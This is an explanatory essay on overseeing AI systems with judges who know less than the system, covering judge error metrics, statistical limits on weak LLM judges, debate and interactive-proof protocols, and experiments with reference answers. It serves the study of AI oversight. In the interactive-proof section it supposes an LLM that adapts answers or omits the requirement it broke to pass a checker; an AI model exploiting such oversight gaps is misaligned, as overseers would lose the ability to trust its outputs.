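# When the overseer knows less of the subject than the AI system it oversees

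## What overseers do, and how to measure whether they do it well

The overseer of an AI system looks at what the system produced and decides whether it is acceptable. The overseer may be a person or a second AI model, and often knows less about the subject than the system does. For example, a patient reads a chatbot's advice about two drugs, a paid rater without legal training compares two explanations of a lease, or a small language model marks a large one's chemistry. The expertise gap is the difference between what the system knows about a subject and what its overseer knows. It seems obvious that a wide gap makes oversight worse. How much worse is harder to say, and depends on what the decision is for and how one counts the mistakes.

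### Where verdicts count

The most visible job is evaluation. Developers and outside researchers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for marking the answers. A script can mark multiple-choice answers, but a page of medical advice needs a judge. For HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). The judge uses a list of criteria like this, called a rubric, to decide whether the answer meets each one, and the points add up to a score. A poor judge produces misleading scores, and people may release, buy or trust the model because of them.

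In training, the verdict becomes a reward, the score that training pushes the model to raise. For mathematics and code, a program can often compare the output with a known solution. For open-ended work, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which an LLM judge (a large language model prompted or trained to grade outputs) assesses each criterion of a rubric and the results are combined into one number, so the reward is only as good as the judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek had the model under training also act as judge on tasks that are hard to verify, and trained it to do the tasks and to judge them together. A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in evaluation, because training moves the model towards whatever the judge accepts.

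The remaining job is checking outputs in use. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, analyses a routine in which a professional asks a model for a piece of work, reviews it, asks again if it falls short, and does the job by hand if no attempt passes. That overseer is an expert, but many overseers are not. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a figure from early 2026 that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions. Each of them has to decide whether to act on the reply.

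### People, models and the price of experts

The natural overseer for a medical answer is a physician, and the natural overseer for a contract is a lawyer. Such domain experts, people qualified in the subject, are expensive. Physicians who assessed triage cases for *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) earned $200 an hour in the United States and $125 elsewhere. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts worked on each of 872 legal tasks, and the reference answers and rubrics cost about $154,000 in total. Experts are also slow. In GDPval, an expert took over an hour on average to make one comparison, and the design called for nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 for every model tested.

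*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine, tested several commercial LLM judges at list prices between $0.0008 and $0.006 per verdict. Its main comparison of 18 models required 110,808 verdicts, which would take a physician roughly 1,850 hours at a minute each. Training is more demanding still because it needs verdicts during the run, and no panel of specialists could keep up.

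So most of the judging falls to non-experts, either human raters without special knowledge of the subject or LLM judges. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines an LLM judge as a model that takes one candidate answer, a pair or a longer list and returns a score, a ranking or a selection. Some judges also receive a reference answer to grade against. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) warns that without one, it is difficult for a model to judge satisfactorily in domains where it lacks the relevant knowledge. A common compromise is for experts to write the rubric or reference answer once and for an LLM judge to apply it thousands of times. The judge then can't use anything the experts knew but didn't write down, unless it knows it too.

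### What an overseer may lack

"Knows less" covers at least three different deficits, and it helps to keep them apart.

An overseer may lack the facts. Hisada and colleagues give the example of a rubric that names a foreign brand of cough syrup. If a translator replaces the brand with a Japanese one and changes nothing else, an accurate statement about the Japanese product's ingredients can lose points because the formulas differ. A judge who knew the Japanese formula, or looked it up, would see the problem.

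An overseer may know the facts and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Someone can know every definition in a proof and miss the step that fails, or read a statistical argument without noticing that it assumes its conclusion. JudgeBench, a set of 350 problems in areas including mathematics and coding, comes close to testing this, because its labels record which of two answers is objectively correct. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 LLM judges on it, and the share of correct verdicts ranged from about 65% to 96% across judges. The researchers had switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, which probably lowered those models' scores on this kind of problem.

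The last deficit is in knowledge of the profession's standards for a good answer, such as which warning a doctor must never omit, how much certainty to express, and when to send the person to someone else. Some of these standards are local conventions. When Hisada and colleagues graded answers first with a translated rubric and then with one that Japanese physicians had adapted, the verdict flipped on 17.7% of the reworded criteria. Regrading identical criteria flipped 7.3% of verdicts, so noise explains only part of the difference. The adapted rubric gave credit for telling people to call 119, the Japanese ambulance number, which an overseer could get wrong even with a perfect command of pharmacology.

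Overseers need different help depending on what they lack. A document can supply a missing fact and a rubric can supply a standard, but neither gives an overseer the ability to follow an argument.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Overseer A accepts every answer. Overseer B rejects 6 of the 10 wrong answers and, by mistake, 9 of the 90 right ones.

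An overseer can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a wrong or harmful output that the overseer passes as good; overseer A makes ten of these and overseer B makes four. A false rejection is a correct output that the overseer marks as bad; A makes none and B makes nine. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict, or on which one judge's verdict matches the truth. In the second case it is the judge's accuracy, which is 90% for A and 87% for B (81 right answers accepted plus 6 wrong ones rejected).

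Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for luck. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two parties gave their verdicts independently, each at its usual rate. B accepts 85% of the answers, and 90% of all the answers are right. By luck, B would accept a right answer on 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 of the items and reject a wrong one on 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so p_e is 0.78. B's kappa is (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), which is about 0.41. For A, the expected and observed agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is 0.

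Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers that the overseer accepts and the share of wrong answers that the overseer rejects. Guessing gives 0.50.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False rejections | 0 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.41 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.75 |

B is plainly the better overseer despite having lower accuracy. About 10% of the answers A passes are wrong, compared with under 5% of those B passes. A simply defers to the system, accepting its answers because it is usually right. Deference is the sensible policy for someone who knows little of the subject and wants a high accuracy score, and it scores higher as systems improve. If the system were right 99% of the time, A would score 99% and B, with the same skill, about 90%.

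A real judge can have higher accuracy than another and still miss more violations. *Balanced Accuracy*, a 2025 paper from Meta by Collot, Fraser and colleagues, compares two judges that looked for safety violations in 1,000 outputs, 83 of which contained one. The judge with 90% accuracy missed 36 violations. The judge with 85% accuracy missed 20 but raised more false alarms, and its balanced accuracy was higher (0.81 against 0.75).

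An imperfect judge also makes the difference between two systems look smaller than it is. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by a fixed factor, which is the share of good outputs the judge accepts minus the share of bad outputs it accepts. This factor equals twice the judge's balanced accuracy, minus one. For B it is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so two systems that are ten points apart will look five points apart. For A it is zero because A accepts every output, so every system scores 100%.

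Collot and colleagues dislike kappa for this purpose because it can fall sharply when one verdict is rare. If the system is right 99% of the time, for example, B's kappa drops from 0.41 to about 0.09, although B is working as well as before. Hisada and colleagues found the same effect when pairs of physicians reviewed their rubric. The physicians agreed on 93.7% of criteria, but kappa was close to zero because almost every criterion was fine. Kappa is still useful when neither party's verdicts are treated as the truth, and it corrects for the chance agreement that can inflate percentages. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement was between 8 and 38 points higher than kappa, with the largest gaps among the weakest judges.

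Balanced accuracy has a weakness too. It treats false acceptances and false rejections as equally bad, though approving a wrong insulin dose is much worse than questioning a correct one. When a study reports the two error rates separately, those are the numbers to read first.

### When the truth is an expert's opinion

The worked example assumes that somebody knows which 90 answers are right. In medicine or law there is often no answer key, so most studies treat expert opinion as the truth. But experts disagree, which limits how high any judge can score. If a physician gives the right yes-or-no verdict 85% of the time, a flawless judge would agree with that physician on only 85% of items and appear wrong on the rest. Two such physicians, making their errors independently, would agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of items. A judge with a 75% agreement rate may therefore be bad, or as good as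 the experts.

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on HealthBench and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Little of this was due to some physicians being harsher or more lenient than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while 81.8% was explained by neither the physician nor the criterion. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones. In GDPval, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them nearly as often, at 66%.

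A judge's measured agreement with experts also depends on which expert opinion is the standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. A judge can also beat the ceiling set by agreement between experts without knowing more than they do. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, an open model, on HealthBench verdicts and found that it matched individual physicians slightly better than they matched one another (0.698 against 0.672 on macro-F1, a score that gives both verdicts equal weight). A judge that follows typical medical opinion would get this result, even if it repeated that opinion's mistakes.

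Agreement among models does not show that their verdicts are reliable. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), people and models judged whether later astronomy papers had answered a given research question. Two human annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.17, while leading models agreed with each other at 0.60. Checking the models only against each other would have made the verdicts seem far more dependable than they were.

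Clearer cases can raise the ceiling on agreement a little. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a case more than doubled the odds that raters disagreed, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference, though the effect explained only about 3% of the variation. Explicit criteria can raise agreement much more. Human raters in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, agreed on 99.8% of pass-or-fail criteria, and the automated rater agreed with them on 96.2%. That shows the criteria were clear, but not that they were right, because judges could also agree perfectly when applying flawed criteria. For example, Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench rubric, merged from several physicians' work, that deducted ten points for suggesting changes to an antidepressant schedule without consulting the psychiatrist but awarded seven for suggesting split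 or skipped doses.

### A gap that moves

The expertise gap between an overseer and the AI system it oversees changes when either of them changes. By late 2026, an LLM judge often knows more about a subject than a lay person but less than the model it grades. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, to apply 41,180 physician-written criteria to the AI summaries in Google's search results. GPT-4.1 reaches a kappa of 0.49 on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6, released ten months later, reaches 0.88.

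A good rubric can make a gap in knowledge between the overseer and the system matter less. Hisada and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, to grade answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and others. Given the physicians' criteria, it matched their verdicts as well as Opus did. Equal knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgment, though. When DeepSeek's model judges its own answers, it knows exactly what it knew when it wrote them, so a false belief that produced a wrong answer is still there when it grades that answer.

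## What mathematics says about a judge weaker than the system

LLM judges are cheap, so they can mark many more answers than experts can. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, under their assumptions, any number of an LLM judge's verdicts is worth at most a doubling of the expert labels if the judge is weaker than the system. For example, if physicians marked 1,000 of a chatbot's answers, a million verdicts from a model that knows less medicine than the chatbot would be worth at most another 1,000 physician labels.

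An older body of theory gives more reason for hope, because it describes judges who can catch a wrong answer even if they could never produce an answer themselves. The two lines of work are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether judging is as hard as answering.

### The true score and the judge's score

Dorner and colleagues give each output a true score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The judge's verdict is a proxy score, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The system's accuracy, b, is the share of outputs that are right. The judge's true positive rate, p, is the share of right outputs it accepts, and its true negative rate, q, is the share of wrong outputs it rejects.

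The judge bias is the accuracy that the judge reports minus the real accuracy:

bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

False acceptances (the first term) raise the reported score, and false rejections (the second) lower it. The agreement rate is

agreement = pb + q(1 − b)

Suppose a system answers correctly 90% of the time (b = 0.90), and a judge classifies 85% of both the correct and the incorrect outputs correctly (p = q = 0.85). The judge accepts 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 of the outputs correctly and 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 by mistake, so the measured accuracy is 78%, a bias of −12 points. Even a million verdicts would only make the 78% estimate more precise, without reducing the bias.

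### How a judge can rank systems backwards

A judge's bias doesn't harm a ranking if it affects every system equally. The judge in the previous section made differences look smaller but kept the order, because it had the same error rates for both systems. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the right label only 60% of the time and otherwise erred at random. It ranked models almost perfectly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

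Real judges make systematic errors. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, which are right on 80 questions out of 100. System X is right on the same 80 and on 5 more, and system Y is right on the same 80 and on 15 more. The judge accepts both systems' answers to the first 80 questions. On the other 20 its own answers are wrong, so it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. X gives 15 wrong answers there and scores 95, while Y gives 5 and scores 85. A system loses a point for every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

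Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens when the questions have two possible answers and every system is right wherever the judge is right. Real models rarely fit that pattern exactly. When Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, judged the ten leading models of mid-2024, it ranked them in the wrong order but did not fully reverse it.

This can happen even when agreement is high. At an agreement rate of r, the bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. In the worst case, one system's score is too high by that much and another's is too low, so the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, the required gap is 30 points. Leading models often differ by a point or two, and separating them would take agreement above 99% on every model in the comparison.

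Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two LLM judges ranked the less accurate of two models higher on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind and Gemma 4 31B put it 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were Gemma 3's. For Mistral Large, p + q − 1, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

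### Correcting many verdicts with a few expert labels

Prediction-powered inference, a method Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's bias and subtracts it. The judge grades a large batch of outputs, and both the judge and experts grade a small random sample. The average gap between the experts' scores and the judge's scores on the sample estimates the bias. In the example, the experts' average would be about 12 points higher than the judge's, and adding 12 points to the judge's 78% gives the right answer of 90%.

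This correction is right on average but noisy, because the gap is estimated from a small sample. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the variance of the corrected estimate is the variance of the gap divided by the number of expert labels. The variance of the gap here is 0.15 − 0.12² = 0.136, while the variance of the experts' own scores is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The corrected estimate is therefore less precise than a simple average of the expert labels.

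A weighted mix of the corrected estimate and the plain expert average solves the problem, because with the best weights it is never less precise than the expert labels alone. Here the best weights are about 37% on the corrected estimate and 63% on the expert average, which bring the variance down to 0.067.

### The factor of two

The size of the gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the true score and the judge's score. If a is the share of outputs that the judge accepts, the formula can be written as

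ρ² = (p + q − 1)² × b(1 − b) / [a(1 − a)]

In the example, ρ² is 0.49 × 0.09 / (0.78 × 0.22), or about 0.26. Dorner and colleagues proved that if an unbiased method treats the judge as a black box, combining n expert labels with any number of the judge's verdicts gives an estimate no more precise than n / (1 − ρ²) expert labels would give alone. With 1,000 expert labels, the judge's verdicts can therefore add the equivalent of at most about 350 more, which reduces the margin of error from about ±1.9 points to ±1.6 at best.

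The main theorem applies to any judge that is weaker than the system in the sense that its agreement rate is at least 50% and no higher than the system's accuracy. For such a judge, ρ² is at most one half, so its verdicts can at most double the effective number of expert labels.

Overseer A from the previous section is exactly at this limit, so the theorem covers judges that agree with the truth no more often than blind acceptance would. For a system that is 90% accurate, the best such judge rejects all ten wrong answers in a hundred, along with ten right ones. With this judge, 1,000 labels are as informative as 1,800 would be without it. That factor of 1.8 gets close to 2 only when the system is almost always right.

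| Judge of a system with b = 0.90 | Agreement | ρ² | 1,000 expert labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer B (p = 0.90, q = 0.60) | 87% | 0.18 | 1,210 |
| Worked example (p = q = 0.85) | 85% | 0.26 | 1,350 |
| Best judge under the condition (p = 0.89, q = 1) | 90% | 0.44 | 1,800 |
| Judge with half the system's error rate (p = q = 0.95) | 95% | 0.61 | 2,530 |
| Judge with a tenth of the system's error rate (p = q = 0.99) | 99% | 0.90 | 9,730 |

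The cap of two does not apply to the last two judges, because they are better than the system. For a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, the cap is 2/ε, which is 4 for the first of these judges and 20 for the second. The judge that ranked X and Y backwards accepts every wrong answer the systems give, and for this kind of judge the factor is never above 1.125.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible gains for real models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies. The factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. These models are old, but the theorem does not depend on particular models, and it applies equally to human raters who are right less often than the system.

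### What the theorem assumes

The scores are binary, and a judge that reports a probability instead gives more information. Even then, the limit of two still holds for prediction-powered inference under a matching condition. When Llama 3.1 405B was the judge, using probabilities raised the gain, but the gain stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Nobody knows p and q beforehand or models how they vary with the question, so evaluators have to use expert labels to estimate the judge's bias for each new system. If the judge is stronger than the system in some subjects, sampling each subject separately can do better in those subjects. In practice this helped little. When Claude judged GPT-4 across the 57 subjects of MMLU, the factor exceeded two in only six.

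The final assumption is that judging is about as hard as answering. The proof needs only the numbers for agreement and accuracy, but this assumption connects those numbers to knowledge. Without it, a judge that would answer the questions badly might still mark the answers very well.

The theorem is also about estimating a system's average score. It doesn't limit how useful a weak judge can be for catching individual bad answers. Overseer B's verdicts add only a fifth to the value of the expert labels, but B stops six out of ten wrong answers.

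### If the judge's error rates are known

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, open the black box. If somebody knew that p and q were both 0.85, the judge's report of 78% would be enough to work out the real accuracy:

(0.78 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.90

Shen and colleagues proved that when the error rates are known, the gain grows without limit as the number of the judge's verdicts increases. In effect, each extra verdict is worth ρ² of an expert label under their formula. In the example, 1,000 expert labels and 10,000 further verdicts would be worth about 3,570 expert labels.

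In practice the rates are never known exactly, and collecting more verdicts doesn't correct a wrong guess. If we assumed that p and q were 0.90, the same report would give an accuracy of 85%, and more verdicts would only make that wrong figure more precise. Shen and colleagues therefore use the expert labels to set a plausible range for each rate and keep the estimate within those ranges. This adds a small bias but reduces noise. On real data it cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with rival methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. These gains are useful, but much smaller than known rates would give.

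Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, ran into the same difficulty when certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit. With 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, every practical method fell short of an ideal test given the judge's error rates. Borrowing the rates from a different model would save labels, but in Fiedler's biology comparison, correcting both models with one shared set of rates put the better model 33 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge, which was further from the truth than the raw verdicts.

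### When checking is easier than answering

For some tasks, judging an answer is clearly easier than producing one. Multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) takes a lot of arithmetic, but Freivalds' check can test a claimed product with much less. The checker picks a random list of zeros and ones and multiplies the claimed product by it. The checker then multiplies the second original matrix by the same list, multiplies the first matrix by the result, and compares the two outcomes. A wrong product fails this check at least half the time, so its chance of passing five independent checks is at most 1 in 32.

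Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions the prover before deciding whether to accept it. With a good procedure, the verifier will probably accept a true claim from an honest prover and probably reject a false claim from any prover, however clever. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover or be able to do the prover's work.

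*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) adds a second model to find the flaws in the first model's argument. The two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The paper treats this claim as an empirical question, and later experiments have tested it.

The theoretical case for debate compares the classes of problems a judge can solve with different kinds of help. A judge working alone for a reasonable amount of time can solve problems in P. A judge who checks one model's answer can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. A judge who watches a debate with many rounds and perfect play can handle PSPACE, the problems that need only a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than the other two.

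For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion). The judge can't count them. Alice must also state the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and the process repeats. After 30 splits they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob can't win.

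*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the judge has to read. One side writes out every step of a computation, and the other either accepts it or points to one wrong step. The judge reads which step it is and checks only that step. For a computation with about a million elementary steps, the judge needs to read 23 bits, 20 to locate the step and 3 to check it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side with the correct answer does better even when its computing time is limited.

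All these judges are short of time but have the knowledge they need. They know the rules of arithmetic or logic, and they never get the last small step wrong. Irving and colleagues say their complexity results are only analogies, and point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. A lay judge of a medical debate is often in that position. If the argument narrows to whether a drug is safe in kidney failure, the judge still has to know or find out the answer.

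### When the overseer cannot carry out the checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for an overseer who makes mistakes. In its main example, an LLM claims that a conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's two sessions must not overlap, then picks one at random and checks it against the records. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each check has at least a 1% chance of finding a violation, whatever the LLM says.

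Let f be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest chance that the overseer does the check correctly. A false claim passes one check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − f). The overseer rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the product of these bounds over the checks passed falls to a chosen level, such as 5%. Zhang and colleagues proved that the overseer then accepts a false claim with probability at most 5%, even if the LLM adapts its answers to the questions. The overseer accepts a true claim with probability at least the product, over all the checks, of c times the chance that the LLM replies adequately.

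Several small checks can be more reliable than one complete check. In a matrix example with assumed figures for human reliability, five Freivalds checks keep false acceptance to 3.3% and accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices in full is an exact test, but the person may make a mistake about 6% of the time, which misses the 5% target. But in the schedule example, with 100 requirements and c = 0.9, the organiser needs more than 300 checks, and the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a correct schedule is then practically zero.

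The guarantee fails if the overseer doesn't know enough to do the checks. Without a lower limit on c above zero, passing a check is no evidence, and the review can never reach the point of acceptance. The limit on f may also fail, because someone who doesn't know what makes a prescription safe can't list all the requirements, and if the LLM writes the list, it may leave out the one it has broken. Overconfidence is even more dangerous. If the calculation uses c = 0.9 but the overseer passes whatever sounds plausible, the real risk can be 100% when the stated risk is 5%. A good average record doesn't justify the assumed value, because c has to hold even for answers that are hard to check.

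Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one model questioned another without prescribed checks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones (32% against 25%). One explanation the researchers offer is that Haiku lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5 on the same exam, accepted 73% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones, but both models were different, so the improvement can't be credited to the questioning model alone.

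## Tests that vary what an LLM judge knows

Claude Haiku may have accepted wrong answers to hard exam questions because it lacked knowledge, but hard questions also tend to have longer arguments and mistakes that are harder to see. An experiment has to separate missing knowledge from everything else that makes an answer hard to judge before it can show that missing knowledge causes bad judging. Researchers do this by sorting questions by whether the judge can answer them itself, or by giving the judge a reference answer and varying its content.

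### Questions the judge can and cannot answer

For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked nine financial analysts to write 160 business and finance questions with worked answers. One is about how a two-year telephone lease affects accounts under an international accounting standard. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and six models answered all 200. Each of the 1,200 answers got three human verdicts, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict.

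Five of the six models then served as judges, so the researchers knew whether each judge had itself answered each question correctly. In one test, the judge saw a right and a wrong answer side by side and had to pick the right one. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and the human experts.

| Judge | Can answer, no reference | Can answer, expert reference | Cannot answer, no reference | Cannot answer, expert reference |
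|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did worse on the questions it couldn't answer, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. When the judges saw the same pairs with the experts' answer in the prompt, most of the loss disappeared. If long or complicated answers had been the main problem, a reference would probably not have helped this much. Every pair contained one right and one wrong answer, so the gap can't come from kappa's tendency to fall when one verdict is rare. When GPT-4o judged single answers, its kappa was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on the others. A reference raised the first to 0.59 and the second to 0.81.

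The recovery may be slightly overstated, because the human annotators also saw the reference answers and were advised to trust them in general. Some of the extra agreement may come from the judge and the annotators following the same answer, including any mistake in it.

A reference answer lets the judge check whether two answers match instead of working out whether one is right. A much weaker model can do that, even if the reference teaches it no accounting. When grading single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references reached a kappa of 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it couldn't. Both are higher than GPT-4o's kappa without references in either group. A reference can therefore also help a judge that can't follow the reasoning, as long as the conclusions are easy to compare.

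The reference has to be correct, but an expert doesn't have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference across all five judges, on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa was 0.69 with human-written answers, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed, and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain an error. Such errors occur in practice. Of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

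An ordinary agreement study would average over the questions a judge can answer and those it can't. Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 95% of the questions it can answer and 60% of the rest. On a benchmark where it can answer 80% of the questions, its agreement rate is 88%. On a harder benchmark where it can answer 40%, the rate is 74%, though the judge is the same. A high agreement rate on easy questions is therefore weak evidence about hard ones, where people most want help.

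### Knowing the answer and using it

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Before You Judge* that LLM judges often fail to spot a wrong answer even when they know the right one. They had 11 judges mark answers from three models, most of them weaker than the judges, on 21 tasks ranging from school arithmetic to MMLU-Pro.

As a judge on MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B scored an F1 of 0.89 on questions it could answer and 0.33 on questions it couldn't. (F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts.) Much of that difference comes from the mix of answers. When a strong judge can't answer a question, weaker models usually can't either, so there are few right answers to accept. The judges also tended to accept too many answers, and on MMLU-Pro the share each one accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were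 right. After Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the answer was right, the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5.

The prompt had told the judges to solve the question themselves before giving a verdict, but they did so with the other model's answer already in view, and a finished answer may be easy to go along with. The researchers then had each judge answer the question separately and put its own answer into the judging prompt as a reference. This added no outside knowledge, but the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average.

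The largest gain was in catching wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that the judge had answered correctly. F1 on this group rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97, depending on the judge. Every answer in the group was wrong, so every rejection was correct. If the researchers calculated F1 in the standard way, with rejection as the positive class, the share of these wrong answers that the judges caught rose from roughly 30–60% to 64–94%.

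But a judge that grades against its own wrong answer rejects correct ones. In Krumdick and colleagues' side-by-side test, giving GPT-4o its own answer as the reference raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it couldn't. On MMLU-Pro, the method helped only judges that could answer more than half the questions.

That makes it a poor remedy for an expertise gap. Suppose a system is right on 90% of questions and its judge on 80%, with independent errors. On 18% of questions only the system is right, and on 8% only the judge is. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the system about 69% of the time. A judge that insists on its own answer in these cases will usually reject a correct one. The judge that ranked systems X and Y backwards in the previous section made this mistake.

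### When the reference contradicts the judge

A judge that can't answer a question has to grade by a reference answer that someone else supplies. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took questions from four datasets and replaced the true reference answer with a false one, which was either unrelated or plausible. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the unrelated replacement was Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and the plausible one was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. They kept only replacements that all 13 judge models judged incorrect.

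The judge then graded two answers, one that matched the reference and one that didn't. It was told to grade by the reference, so the matching answer counted as correct even when it was false. Guessing would score 50%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the judges lost on SciQ, a set of science questions, when a false reference replaced the true one.

| Judge | Loss with an unrelated false reference | Loss with a plausible false reference |
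|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, which is no better than guessing. The loss was greatest on answers that matched the false reference, which the judges often marked as incorrect. Losses were larger when the swapped-in name was a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model is likely to have weaker beliefs. Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no safer. That holds among models without built-in reasoning, where Qwen 2.5 32B was more affected than the 7B version. Models that reason before answering did far better, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset.

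A more direct instruction only partly reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ with unrelated references, from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2, apparently because the reasoning gave it more chances to argue from its prior beliefs.

Not all of this is clearly a failure. A judge that refuses to accept Joyce John II as a goalkeeper is factually correct. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges overrule a faulty reference and grade the answer correctly as a result, which is useful if many references contain errors. When the overseer knows less than the system, the more worrying case is a true reference that contradicts the judge's mistaken belief.

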